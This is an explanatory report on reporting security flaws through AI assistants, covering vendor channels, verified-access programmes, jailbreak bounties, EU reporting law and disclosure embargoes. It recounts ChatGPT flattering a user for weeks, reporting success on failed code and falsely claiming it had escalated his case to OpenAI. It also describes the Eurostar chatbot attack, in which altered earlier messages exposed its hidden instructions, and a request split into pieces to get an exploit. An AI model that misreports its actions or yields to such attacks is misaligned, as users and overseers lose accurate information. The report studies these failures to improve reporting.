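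### Verified access: who qualifies and what changes

Anthropic and OpenAI relax some safeguards for people and organisations they have checked. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI through Daybreak, which was still called Trusted Access for Cyber in June 2026. The table shows the terms in early December 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
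| Who can apply | Researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters with a paid plan and government photo ID | Adults, subject to a review of their identity and intended use |
| Work it covers | Includes malware analysis, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Includes malware analysis, sorting vulnerabilities and checking patches |
| What changes | Fewer interruptions on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
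| Tiers for organisations only | Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, and Specialized Access, for critical infrastructure such as power grids | Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |

Verification would help the user in report A with the middle of the ranking. Anthropic explicitly allows independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, and it aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. But an individual cannot get Anthropic's permission to develop exploits. OpenAI similarly reserves its most permissive models for organisations. One of these models is GPT-5.6-Cyber, and The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer high-risk requests.

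A programmer who happens upon one crash will probably never apply to Anthropic's programme. They would have to prove their identity and describe their security work, and Anthropic requires data retention from nearly everyone in the programme, which may be unwelcome if the details are under embargo. The library's maintainers are much better candidates because they have a continuing need for access, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) specifically invites open-source maintainers to apply. The reporter can therefore document the crash without being verified and leave a verified maintainer to investigate how bad it is.

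Neither scheme helps with Report B. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and a customer has no such permission for the shop's website. The shop also can't extend its own access to the chatbot, because OpenAI forbids customer-facing use of Daybreak and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model.

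Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the programmes also give AI companies a new power to help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic may turn down an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates, or be more cautious if it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. There are sensible reasons for these limits, but some honest defenders will still be under the standard safeguards, so those safeguards need to allow ordinary reporting.

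### Working through report A

Suppose the library in report A reads pictures. The user has run it with a memory checker, a tool that stops a program at its first invalid memory access, and has pasted the resulting trace along with the relevant source code. They ask what the crash means, how to report it, and whether the assistant can write "a working exploit so they take it seriously". A good reply might read:

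> The library is writing past the end of a block of memory while it reads the picture's colour table. The block has room for 256 colours, but the colour count in your file is set to 300, and the code doesn't check it. This could be a security problem if a program opens pictures from strangers, because the sender chooses both the count and the colours. So far we only know that it causes a crash. It would help to try the file on the newest release. If it still crashes, you could make a copy, remove anything the crash doesn't need, including any personal image, and send that smaller file to the maintainers with the exact version, your operating system and build settings, the command you ran and the trace. Adding `if (colour_count > 256) return ERROR_BAD_FILE;` before the code that copies the colours should prevent the overflow, but I haven't tested it. I won't turn the crash into an attack that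 takes over a computer, and the maintainers can fix the missing check without one. If you tell me which versions you tested, I can draft the report now. I'd avoid posting the file publicly in the meantime.

This reply gives the user an explanation, a possible patch and a way to make a smaller file that reproduces the bug. That file saves the maintainers time, and they can later add it to their automatic tests to catch the bug if it returns. Anthropic likewise includes guidance and, where possible, a patch or other mitigation with the vulnerability reports it sends. The warning about the patch is necessary because AI-written patches can be wrong, as the curl team found.

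If the maintainers answer that a crash in a picture viewer isn't serious, the assistant can help the user add facts from the trace and the source code, such as how many bytes the library writes past the block and whether the file controls their values. Those facts are often enough to decide whether a bug deserves urgent treatment. If the maintainers still want to know whether a takeover is possible, they can investigate it themselves.

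The user might also accept the refusal and then ask for the attack in pieces. They could ask first what sits next to the block in memory, then which colour values would overwrite it, and finally how to find the program's addresses on somebody else's computer. Linder and colleagues warn that existing refusal policies can fail when users split up a request this way. The first question might help explain the bug's impact, but with the third, the user is asking how to attack another machine. The assistant should consider each new answer together with those it has already given, and return to helping with the report once the answers would add up to an attack.

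## Finding who should receive the report

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can fix the flaw. Who that is depends on where the flaw is, not on which assistant the reporter used.

| Where the flaw is | Where to send the report first |
|---|---|
| An open-source project | The project's private reporting form or security email address |
| A company's product or website | The company's bug bounty or disclosure programme, or the contact in its security.txt file |
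| The operator's own product | The operator's security team |
| The software around the model, as in a cross-user leak | The security team of whichever company runs the product where the leak appeared |
| The model's behaviour, as in a jailbreak | The developer's safety channel |
| Many vendors' products | A coordinator, and any vendors the reporter can reach directly |

A coordinator is also the fallback for the other rows if nobody answers.

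### Looking for a vendor's channel

*security.txt* is a standard for a text file, kept in a fixed place on a company's website, that explains how to report security problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's file listed its bug bounty page, an email address, its disclosure policy and a key for encrypting messages. An assistant with web access can check for this file in seconds. If there isn't one, the assistant can look for the company on bug bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, then search the company's site for a disclosure policy.

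Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, ran much the same search for 264 companies that build AI products. They found no channel for 96 of them, or 36%. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran disclosure programmes that don't pay, and 21 companies gave only a contact address. Some of the 96 may have a channel that the search missed, but a channel that researchers can't find after repeated checks is unlikely to help a customer. Among companies that develop models, only 8% lacked a channel.

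For report A, the user should look for the library's security policy, which is usually stored with its source code. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) describes how the company reports flaws it finds in other people's software, and its approach would suit this user too. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's own procedure, prefers security email addresses or private GitHub reports, and avoids public issue trackers by default. If the maintainers offer no private channel, the user can post a public message asking for one without mentioning the crash.

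In report B, the customer is already talking to the shop's own chatbot, so the quickest route is a ticket from the chatbot to the shop's security team, if the shop has given it a tool for that. Otherwise the chatbot should give the customer the shop's security contact. A small shop may not have one, in which case the customer can phone or email customer service and ask them to alert whoever runs the website. Piao and colleagues left out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, so their figures don't show how often such shops lack a security contact.

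### Security flaws and model-behaviour flaws

Flaws in an assistant are harder to report to the right place because developers divide them into two kinds, and reports of each kind usually go to different places. A security flaw lets someone reach data or systems that should be closed to them. A model-behaviour flaw makes the model write something it shouldn't, such as an invented fact or instructions for a weapon.

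OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, covers technical vulnerabilities that threaten the company's systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through "dedicated channels". In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for some problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cases in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, but not jailbreaks. OpenAI's safety and security teams may pass reports between this bounty and the security bounty, so a report sent to the wrong one by mistake could still reach the right team.

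Anthropic divides reports in a similar way. Its public bug bounty on HackerOne covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and reports of them go to an email address instead. The table shows the main channels the two companies have described.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | Security Bug Bounty | Public bug bounty |
| Harmful answers and ordinary jailbreaks | A form for reporting content | Email |
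| Jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats | Occasional private bounties, by application | A public form, or a bounty by application |

According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. An assistant should mention these restrictions before a user applies, since someone who wants to publish may prefer the form.

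These channels also change often enough that an assistant should look up the current page and give the user a link to it, not recite the details from memory. Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May 2026 and moved reporting to the public bounty. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, lists a different email address for jailbreaks than the bounty page does. A correct address doesn't guarantee a reply. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a researcher's complaint that Anthropic didn't answer emails about such flaws.

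### Why jailbreaks are usually out of scope

Piao and colleagues collected the 264 companies' policies up to August 2025, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Jailbreaks came up 11 times, and companies accepted them in three of those cases, which is the paper's 27%. One more acceptance would have raised that figure to 36%. About 1% of all 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreaks.

Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. OpenAI argued that such problems aren't separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty on each jailbreak, since a company might otherwise pay for thousands of wordings of the same trick. They are weaker grounds for giving people nowhere to report jailbreaks, because a developer can still use the reports to improve its safeguards.

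Piao and colleagues describe an opposing view based on outcomes, in which a command that exposes private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker tricked a database or a language model. The policies mostly agree when they describe flaws by their effects. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were in scope, as were 10 of the 14 mentions of prompt injection. Only one of the seven mentions of hallucinations was in scope.

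A reporter should describe what the flaw lets someone do. "A hidden instruction in a web page made the assistant send my calendar to a stranger" is much easier to route than "I found a jailbreak". If a company's policy doesn't mention AI, the report is still worth sending. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, didn't mention AI flaws, but Cursor had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. A few companies refuse such reports. Skroutz, for example, explicitly excluded its AI chatbot.

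### Where report C belongs

Report C could fall on either side of this division. If the text came from a stranger's file, the report describes a security flaw of a kind companies nearly always accept, but if the model made the text up, it describes a hallucination, which most companies reject. As the Bugcrowd case showed, neither the user nor the assistant can tell which it is.

The report should go to the security channel, because a real leak could continue to expose people if the report went to the wrong inbox, while a mistaken security report would take up only some of a reviewer's time. OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty is the place to report access to data beyond a user's permissions. OpenAI also accepts encrypted reports of security incidents and asks people to send those immediately. The title could be "Possible exposure of another user's data", which describes the risk without claiming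 that the text is real.

Anthropic's bounty rules require a working proof of concept, and Anthropic won't pay for a report it can't reproduce. Report C probably can't meet either condition, so the user should say so and ask the developer to check its records. Anthropic also forbids researchers to keep other people's data and asks them to disclose any accidental access, which is another reason to leave the text out of the report.

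If the text appeared in another company's product, the user should write to that company first, since the text may have come from its own document store. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another developer's model either forward relevant reports to that developer or tell researchers which AI services they use. Few users could work out which services a company uses. If the company doesn't answer and the user knows which developer supplies the model, they can report to the developer as well.

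### Lost reports and a blackmail accusation at Eurostar

Sending a report to the right address is not always enough. In 2025 Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a security firm, tested the website chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that the website sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every message, but the server checked only the newest message. Donald could alter earlier messages to get around the chatbot's safeguards and make it reveal its hidden instructions. Donald could also make the chatbot return web code that ran in the chat window.

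According to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, the firm wrote to the address in Eurostar's disclosure policy on 11 June and 18 June and received no answer. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the firm next contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar replied that the firm should use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and introduced a new form, and it said it had no record of the report.

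Eurostar suggested the researchers were attempting blackmail, although Donald said they had made no threat. Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the first email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025). Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost when the programme moved.

Most of this account comes from Pen Test Partners. Eurostar told City AM that it had addressed the issues promptly, that the chatbot had no access to other systems, and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. The flaws seem modest, since Donald didn't show that they could harm another customer. But the email would also have gone unread if it had described a serious leak.

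An assistant can help a reporter prepare for this. The reporter should keep a dated copy of the report and any receipt. If there is no answer, they should check whether the vendor has changed its procedure, submit the report again if it has, and then try a named person. The assistant could draft a follow-up like this one:

> I reported a security problem in your chatbot on 11 June, using the address in your disclosure policy, and I haven't had a reply. Could you confirm that it reached the right team, or tell me where to send it again? I'm not asking for payment.

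The last sentence is there because a vendor may be nervous about a stranger who keeps writing about a weakness in its systems. Mentioning a planned publication date is normal, but putting it next to a request for money can look like extortion. Anthropic's rules, for example, forbid researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw.

### When to go to a coordinator

If follow-ups fail, the reporter can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. There is no universal rule about how long to wait. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to take its own findings to a coordinator if a maintainer hasn't responded within 15 days. The policy's new timelines apply to vulnerabilities Anthropic reports from January 2027. By the 15-day standard, Pen Test Partners could have gone to a coordinator on 26 June, 11 days before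 the LinkedIn message. In some circumstances, OpenAI may share its findings with coordinators or CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent.

Fifteen days is reasonable for report A if nobody is attacking the library. It is much too long for report B, the most urgent of the three, and that customer should try the shop's other contacts on the same day.

A coordinator is also useful from the start when a flaw affects many vendors. Suppose the maintainers of ten other picture libraries copied the faulty code in report A. The user might know of only two of them, and a fix published by one would show attackers where to look in the rest. A coordinator can help find the others and arrange for all the maintainers to release fixes at the same time.

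### One form for several recipients

Flaws in AI models often affect several companies too, because the same jailbreak may work on many models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find such a flaw to send a separate report to each company. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, run or proposed by developers, coordinators and incident databases, and found that sending separate reports can be a lot of work. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had 53. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know which reporting channels existed.

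Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT/CC's form and the AI Incident Database. Anthropic has since changed its programme, so this count may be out of date. Anonymity could matter to the customer in report B, who has seen a stranger's order and may fear being accused of hacking. But a vendor can't ask an anonymous reporter questions unless the form provides a way to reply.

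FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, lets people fill in one form and send it to several recipients. The person first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise they enter details such as the model and version, and FLARE-AI suggests recipients and produces a machine-readable report. The person can download the report without sending it, and FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default.

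This could help with report C, particularly if the user doesn't know whether the operator or the developer caused the problem. But the suggested recipients can include public incident databases as well as companies that can fix the problem. Although FLARE-AI's design limits those databases to public information, a reporter with an unfixed exploit should still check the list of recipients before sending anything.

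Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the team remove confusing questions. A company that receives a report through FLARE-AI may still reject it as out of scope.

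### Does typing a flaw into a chat count as reporting it?

Under their published disclosure policies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treats a flaw that a user types into a chat as a submitted report. The policies cover flaws in the companies' own systems, which people must submit through the channels above, and flaws that the companies themselves find in other companies' software. Report A fits neither category, because the user found the flaw in a third-party library.

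Anthropic's policy on "Claude-discovered vulnerabilities" covers vulnerabilities that Anthropic discovers, and it generally excludes reports from outside researchers. The title could suggest that the policy also covers any vulnerability Claude finds in a user's chat. Suppose the user in report A asks Claude to read the library's source code, and Claude notices a second memory error. A human security researcher generally confirms each of Anthropic's own findings before Anthropic reports it, but the user can't assume that anyone at Anthropic will confirm this error or contact the maintainers.

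OpenAI's outbound policy has a similar gap. It covers flaws that OpenAI finds by reviewing code, including with AI agents, or while using other companies' software, but it doesn't mention flaws that customers describe to ChatGPT.

The closest thing to a report button in the chat is the feedback feature. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Anthropic Usage Policy*, which reproduces Anthropic's terms, users can report inaccurate, biased or harmful output with a thumbs-down button or by email. The button may help with report C by drawing Anthropic's attention to the right conversation, but the user should still send a security report. It doesn't help with reports A and B, because the feedback goes to Anthropic rather than to the library's maintainers or the shop.

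Developers could close the gap by searching chats for vulnerabilities and reporting them, but they would then collect unfixed exploits for thousands of other companies' products, some of them under embargo. Many of the users who shared them wouldn't have agreed to this. Maintainers could also receive a flood of crashes that users had never meant to report. It would be safer for the assistant to draft the report, name the correct recipient, and let the user decide whether to send it.

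## Passing the report on, and saying truthfully what was sent

An assistant that fails to send a report may still write that it sent it, where an email program would show an error. If the reporter believes the assistant, they have no reason to keep trying to reach the vendor.

### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes what followed. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT called Brooks's loose ideas about numbers revolutionary and told him they could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. At first it wrote real programs to test this, but when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks asked more than 50 times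 whether any of it was real, and each time ChatGPT assured him that it was.

ChatGPT then told Brooks to warn people, drafted the messages, and suggested he add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously. He contacted the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, among others, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his later lawsuit against OpenAI. He also phoned Canada's cybersecurity centre and insisted that the person who answered write down his message. He describes himself in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) as "trying to warn them of something that doesn't exist".

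The only person who replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, asked for proof of the exploits. ChatGPT should have asked for that before it drafted anything. A claim to have cracked an encryption key is easy to test, since someone else can encrypt a short message with a new key of the same length and see whether the program recovers it. ChatGPT instead told Brooks that people weren't answering because his findings were so serious.

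Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "approaching 0%". Gemini was better placed to judge because it hadn't seen his conversation with ChatGPT. When the Times gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the middle of that conversation, both responded with much the same encouragement as ChatGPT. Before sending an alarming report, a user could therefore describe the claim in a new chat with memory turned off, or to a person who hasn't helped develop it.

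Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later told him that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation as a high-severity incident. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that these claims were false. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, read the transcript and found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

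ChatGPT had also said that Brooks's words automatically triggered a moderation flag. OpenAI has automated checks, so a flag was possible, but Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports Adler's finding that ChatGPT cannot see whether such flags exist. ChatGPT could truthfully have said only that OpenAI might check conversations automatically and that it didn't know whether anyone would read this one.

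Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself rather than rely on ChatGPT's assurances. The first replies were formulaic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Eventually a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI did not mention the false claims of escalation in its statement.

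Brooks's case was extreme, but a much shorter conversation can go wrong in a similar way. In an undated post on OpenAI's forum titled *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, a self-described amateur writes that ChatGPT announced a "critical discovery in the system" and told them to report it to OpenAI, which they did.

### What an assistant can truthfully say

An assistant should base any statement about sending a report on the result that its tool returned. The wording depends on how far the report has got:

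| What has happened | What the assistant can say |
|---|---|
| The assistant has no tool for sending reports | "I can't send this to anyone. Here is the address and a draft you can send." |
| The tool returned an error, or nothing | "I tried to open a ticket but got no confirmation, so please don't assume it arrived." |
| The tool returned a ticket number | "I've opened ticket 4817. I can't see whether anyone has read it." |
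| The ticket system shows that a person has accepted it | "Someone on the security team accepted the ticket at 14:20." |

The assistant should be just as careful about promises. ChatGPT told Brooks that it could work while he slept, which it couldn't do. An assistant that can't act after the conversation ends shouldn't say it will "keep an eye out for a reply".

An operator can sensibly instruct a model to be honest about this, but can also add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. When the ticket system accepts a report, the application can display a receipt in a box that the model can't write in. Users would then learn that no ticket exists unless the box appears. The operator should also test the chatbot with the ticket tool switched off. A tester can ask it to escalate something, insist, and then demand proof, as Brooks did.

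### A working handoff for report B

Suppose the shop in report B has given its chatbot a tool that opens security tickets. The ticket might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers may be able to open other people's orders |
| Received | Saturday, 14:02, through the website chatbot |
| What the customer did | Opened one of their own orders, then changed the last digit of the order number in the link |
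| What the customer saw | One order that wasn't theirs, number 20318 |
| Signs of an attack | The customer has seen none |
| Checked by | Nobody yet; the chatbot did not try the link |
| Contact | The customer agrees to an email about this ticket |
| Owner | The security lead on call, by name, with a named deputy |

The ticket leaves out the name and address on the stranger's order. The security team can look those up from the order number if it needs to warn that person, and nobody else who sees the ticket learns them. The ticket also leaves out the full transcript, because the customer may have discussed a refund and their bank details before reporting the exploit.

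The ticket shouldn't go into the ordinary support queue. Dozens of employees and contractors may be able to read that queue, and the exploit is one sentence long. For flaws it reports to other companies, OpenAI uses a restricted mailing list and has a security programme manager keep the records. A small company could manage with a private folder and one responsible person.

Naming that person matters because reports can sit unread in a shared inbox for months. Eurostar published an address for security reports but still overlooked a report from Pen Test Partners. If the owner hasn't accepted the shop's ticket within, say, an hour, the system should alert the deputy.

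The chatbot could then reply:

> Thank you for telling us. I've opened ticket 4817 with our security team and explained that changing the order number in the link can show someone else's order. I gave them the number of the order you saw, but not the name or address on it. I can't see whether anyone has read the ticket yet. The team aims to reply within four hours. If you hear nothing by then, you can phone the number on our contact page and quote the ticket. In the meantime, I'd ask you not to open any more orders or share the method with anyone.

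The four hours must come from the shop. If the shop hasn't set a target, the chatbot shouldn't invent one.

The customer hasn't asked for a ticket, but they told the shop about a problem with its own website and presumably expect its staff to hear about it. The chatbot does need to ask whether the security team may contact them. It shouldn't promise anonymity, since the shop can probably identify a logged-in customer from its records.

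### Whether to contact a vendor unasked

The reporter's consent matters more when the vendor is a third party. Suppose the assistant in report A can send email from the user's account. It could write to the library's maintainers as soon as the crash looked serious, without asking the user.

This has some merit, because the maintainers could start work sooner, and a user who says "I'll report it tomorrow" may never do it. That would leave the people who run the library exposed, though they never agreed to the delay.

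But an email from the user's account goes out in the user's name. The user may have promised to keep the details private, or may work for a company whose lawyers check such messages first. In report A the user tested a library on their own computer, but someone who probed a company's website might be admitting in writing that they did so without permission. Pen Test Partners followed Eurostar's own procedure and was still accused of blackmail.

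The user could also lose credit or a reward, because bounty programmes often pay only for the first report of a flaw. If the assistant sends a hasty version that the vendor rejects, reviewers may treat the user's better report as a duplicate, as happened when Adam Uzonyi reported the suspected ChatGPT leak a second time.

False alarms are the other large problem. At an hour or more per report, a thousand mistaken emails would take up at least a thousand hours of developers' time. In the Brooks case, a person had to send each warning. If ChatGPT could have sent them itself, it might have contacted many more people, and it had already treated silence as a reason to continue.

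Asking the reporter before sending usually takes a few seconds, because they are already in the conversation, and this is rarely too slow even in an emergency. The assistant can show the draft and the recipient's address and ask, "Shall I send this?"

Asking the user before passing a report on may be too slow if the user is away. For example, an assistant working through a company's server logs overnight might find an attack in progress. It should alert the user or the company's on-call staff, who can decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. The user can also give permission beforehand, such as by instructing the assistant to send any crash it confirms in a particular library to that library's private reporting address. This counts as consent if the user has specified the recipient and what the assistant may include.

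The hardest case is a user who refuses to report the problem. For example, a user might have convincing evidence that someone is altering the doses on a hospital's drug pumps, but won't tell the hospital for fear of prosecution. The assistant should say clearly that patients could be in danger, and offer to help the user report it anonymously or approach a coordinator. It still shouldn't email the hospital on its own, because the evidence could be fabricated or misunderstood, and a hospital that disconnected working pumps because of a false warning could harm patients.

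A developer could reasonably decide to send such cases to a human reviewer, who could contact the hospital if the evidence held up. This would mean that staff sometimes read private conversations, and users should know about the review process before they confide in the assistant. The assistant could then truthfully say that it had referred the case to a reviewer.

### Human review of reports that AI has found

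OpenAI and Anthropic face a version of the same problem when their own AI systems find flaws in other people's software. Neither company's policy lets the AI system decide whether to send a report. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews any flaw an automated system finds before the company reports it. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it.

Anthropic generally has a researcher check each finding too. It labels reports that came from AI, and before sending many to one project, it tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt from the pacing, but the policy doesn't exempt them from human review.

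Both companies put a specialist between the AI system and the vendor, even though their own security teams chose the targets and ran the tools. An assistant that emailed vendors on its own initiative would have less supervision and probably worse evidence. But the policies don't settle the question of a reporter's consent, because the companies are reporting their own discoveries.

Nor does a user's approval amount to the same kind of review. Brooks had every opportunity to read the warnings that ChatGPT drafted for him, and he sent them because he couldn't tell that the mathematics was wrong. The user in report A may be equally unable to judge the assistant's explanation of a memory error, but they can rerun the crashing file and confirm the version number. The report should distinguish what they checked from what they didn't:

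> An AI assistant helped me write this report. I ran the attached file on the newest release myself, and it crashed every time. I haven't been able to check the assistant's explanation of the cause.

The maintainers can then decide how much to trust each part. The last sentence also means the reporter doesn't have to defend an explanation they don't understand.

### When a chat message may start a legal clock

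Some recipients have legal deadlines once they learn of a problem. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report certain security problems in connected products to the authorities. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026, although most of the Act's other requirements apply from December 2027. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so neither the reporter nor the assistant has to file anything.

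The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out two kinds of reportable event, actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. The deadlines are:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |
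| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the 72-hour notification |

A manufacturer files these reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they also go to a national incident response team. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready* that the reports don't normally become public. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that breaching a reporting duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

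The duty applies to a vulnerability only when there is "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor", according to the Act's definition, which Brombach (2026) quotes in *CRA Reporting*. The crash in report A therefore doesn't start a reporting deadline under the CRA, however dangerous it may be. If attackers exploited it in products that contain the library, the manufacturers of those products would have to report it. The duty also applies to stewards, which are organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they take part in development.

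Report B probably falls outside the CRA, which, according to Addleshaw Goddard, mostly excludes software that runs remotely and that users merely access. The CRA could apply if the shop also has a mobile app that depends on the same order system. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is more likely to set a deadline. If it applies, the shop may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that a customer has seen someone else's order. A real leak in report C could create the same duty. It might also be a severe incident under the CRA if the assistant counts as a covered product, even though no attacker was involved.

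The reporting deadline then depends on when a company becomes "aware". The Commission published guidance on the CRA in July 2026. In the risk consultancy Thomas Murray's summary, a manufacturer is aware once a prompt initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to use it to interpret the CRA consistently. Addleshaw Goddard adds that manufacturers don't control how they find out, and that a customer complaint can start the reporting period.

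It is unsettled whether a complaint typed to a chatbot can make the manufacturer aware of an attack before any employee has read it. Suppose a customer tells a smart-lock manufacturer's chatbot at 14:00 on Saturday that a stranger has used a flaw to unlock their door, and pastes a log showing it. An employee reads the chat at 09:00 on Monday and confirms the attack by 10:00. If the manufacturer became aware when the customer sent the message, the early warning was due at 14:00 on Sunday and is already late. If it became aware when the employee confirmed the attack, the warning is due by 10:00 on Tuesday.

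The later time fits the guidance's wording better, since one customer's message rarely provides reasonable certainty. But the guidance also calls for a prompt assessment, and a company that invites customers to report problems to a chatbot will struggle to argue that it was free to leave those reports unread all weekend. That argument is even weaker if the company uses the assistant for triage and the assistant has already classified the attack as real. A regulator could well decide that the company became aware at some point on Saturday, when a prompt assessment would have confirmed the attack.

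The manufacturer's safest course is to have someone on call at weekends and to plan as if the reporting deadline runs from the message's arrival. It should record when the message arrived, when an employee read it and when the team reached a conclusion. The official form may not include these times, because the fields that Werry and colleagues list include a detection time for severe incidents but not for exploited vulnerabilities.

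The chatbot should open the ticket immediately and leave the legal question to staff. It has no reason to wait for a complete technical description, because, according to Addleshaw Goddard, the manufacturer's early warning need only identify the event as reportable and name the EU countries where the product is available.

Reporting may become simpler under a proposal called the Digital Omnibus, which would let companies report under the CRA, the GDPR and related laws through one entry point. Shortly before the CRA duties began, Addleshaw Goddard said the proposal was still in the legislative process and would not change the laws' different thresholds and deadlines.

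## Deciding how long to keep the details private

Once the vendor has the report, the reporter and the vendor must decide when to make it public. Finders have commonly given vendors 90 days to release a fix. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, both announced much shorter deadlines. By then, the Linux kernel's developers had already stopped treating bugs found with AI as secrets. An assistant helping with report A therefore can't rely on its memory of the 90-day deadline.

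### What an embargo buys and costs

An embargo on report A gives the library's maintainers time to write and test a fix while very few people know that a malformed picture can crash it. It also lets other projects that include the library prepare their updates, so that everyone can release on the same day. Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing program Samba, argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that releasing together matters more than it used to because language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch. If one project ships the fix a week after the others, attackers have a week to build an exploit from the others' patch and use it against that project's users.

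The drawback of secrecy is that people can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of. Some of the library's users might have stopped opening strangers' pictures for a few weeks if they had known about the flaw. The Linux kernel's developers also think secrecy tends to produce worse fixes, because a small group may overlook legitimate uses of the code and can't test as widely. And if an attacker already knows about the flaw, as Rauch warned in 1999, the embargo mostly keeps information from defenders.

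In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, before the flaws were due to be made public. Researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI had reported the flaws and, according to The Hacker News, planned to disclose them on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and PHP published fixes on the 21st. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Mass attacks began shortly after the fixes came out, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install them.

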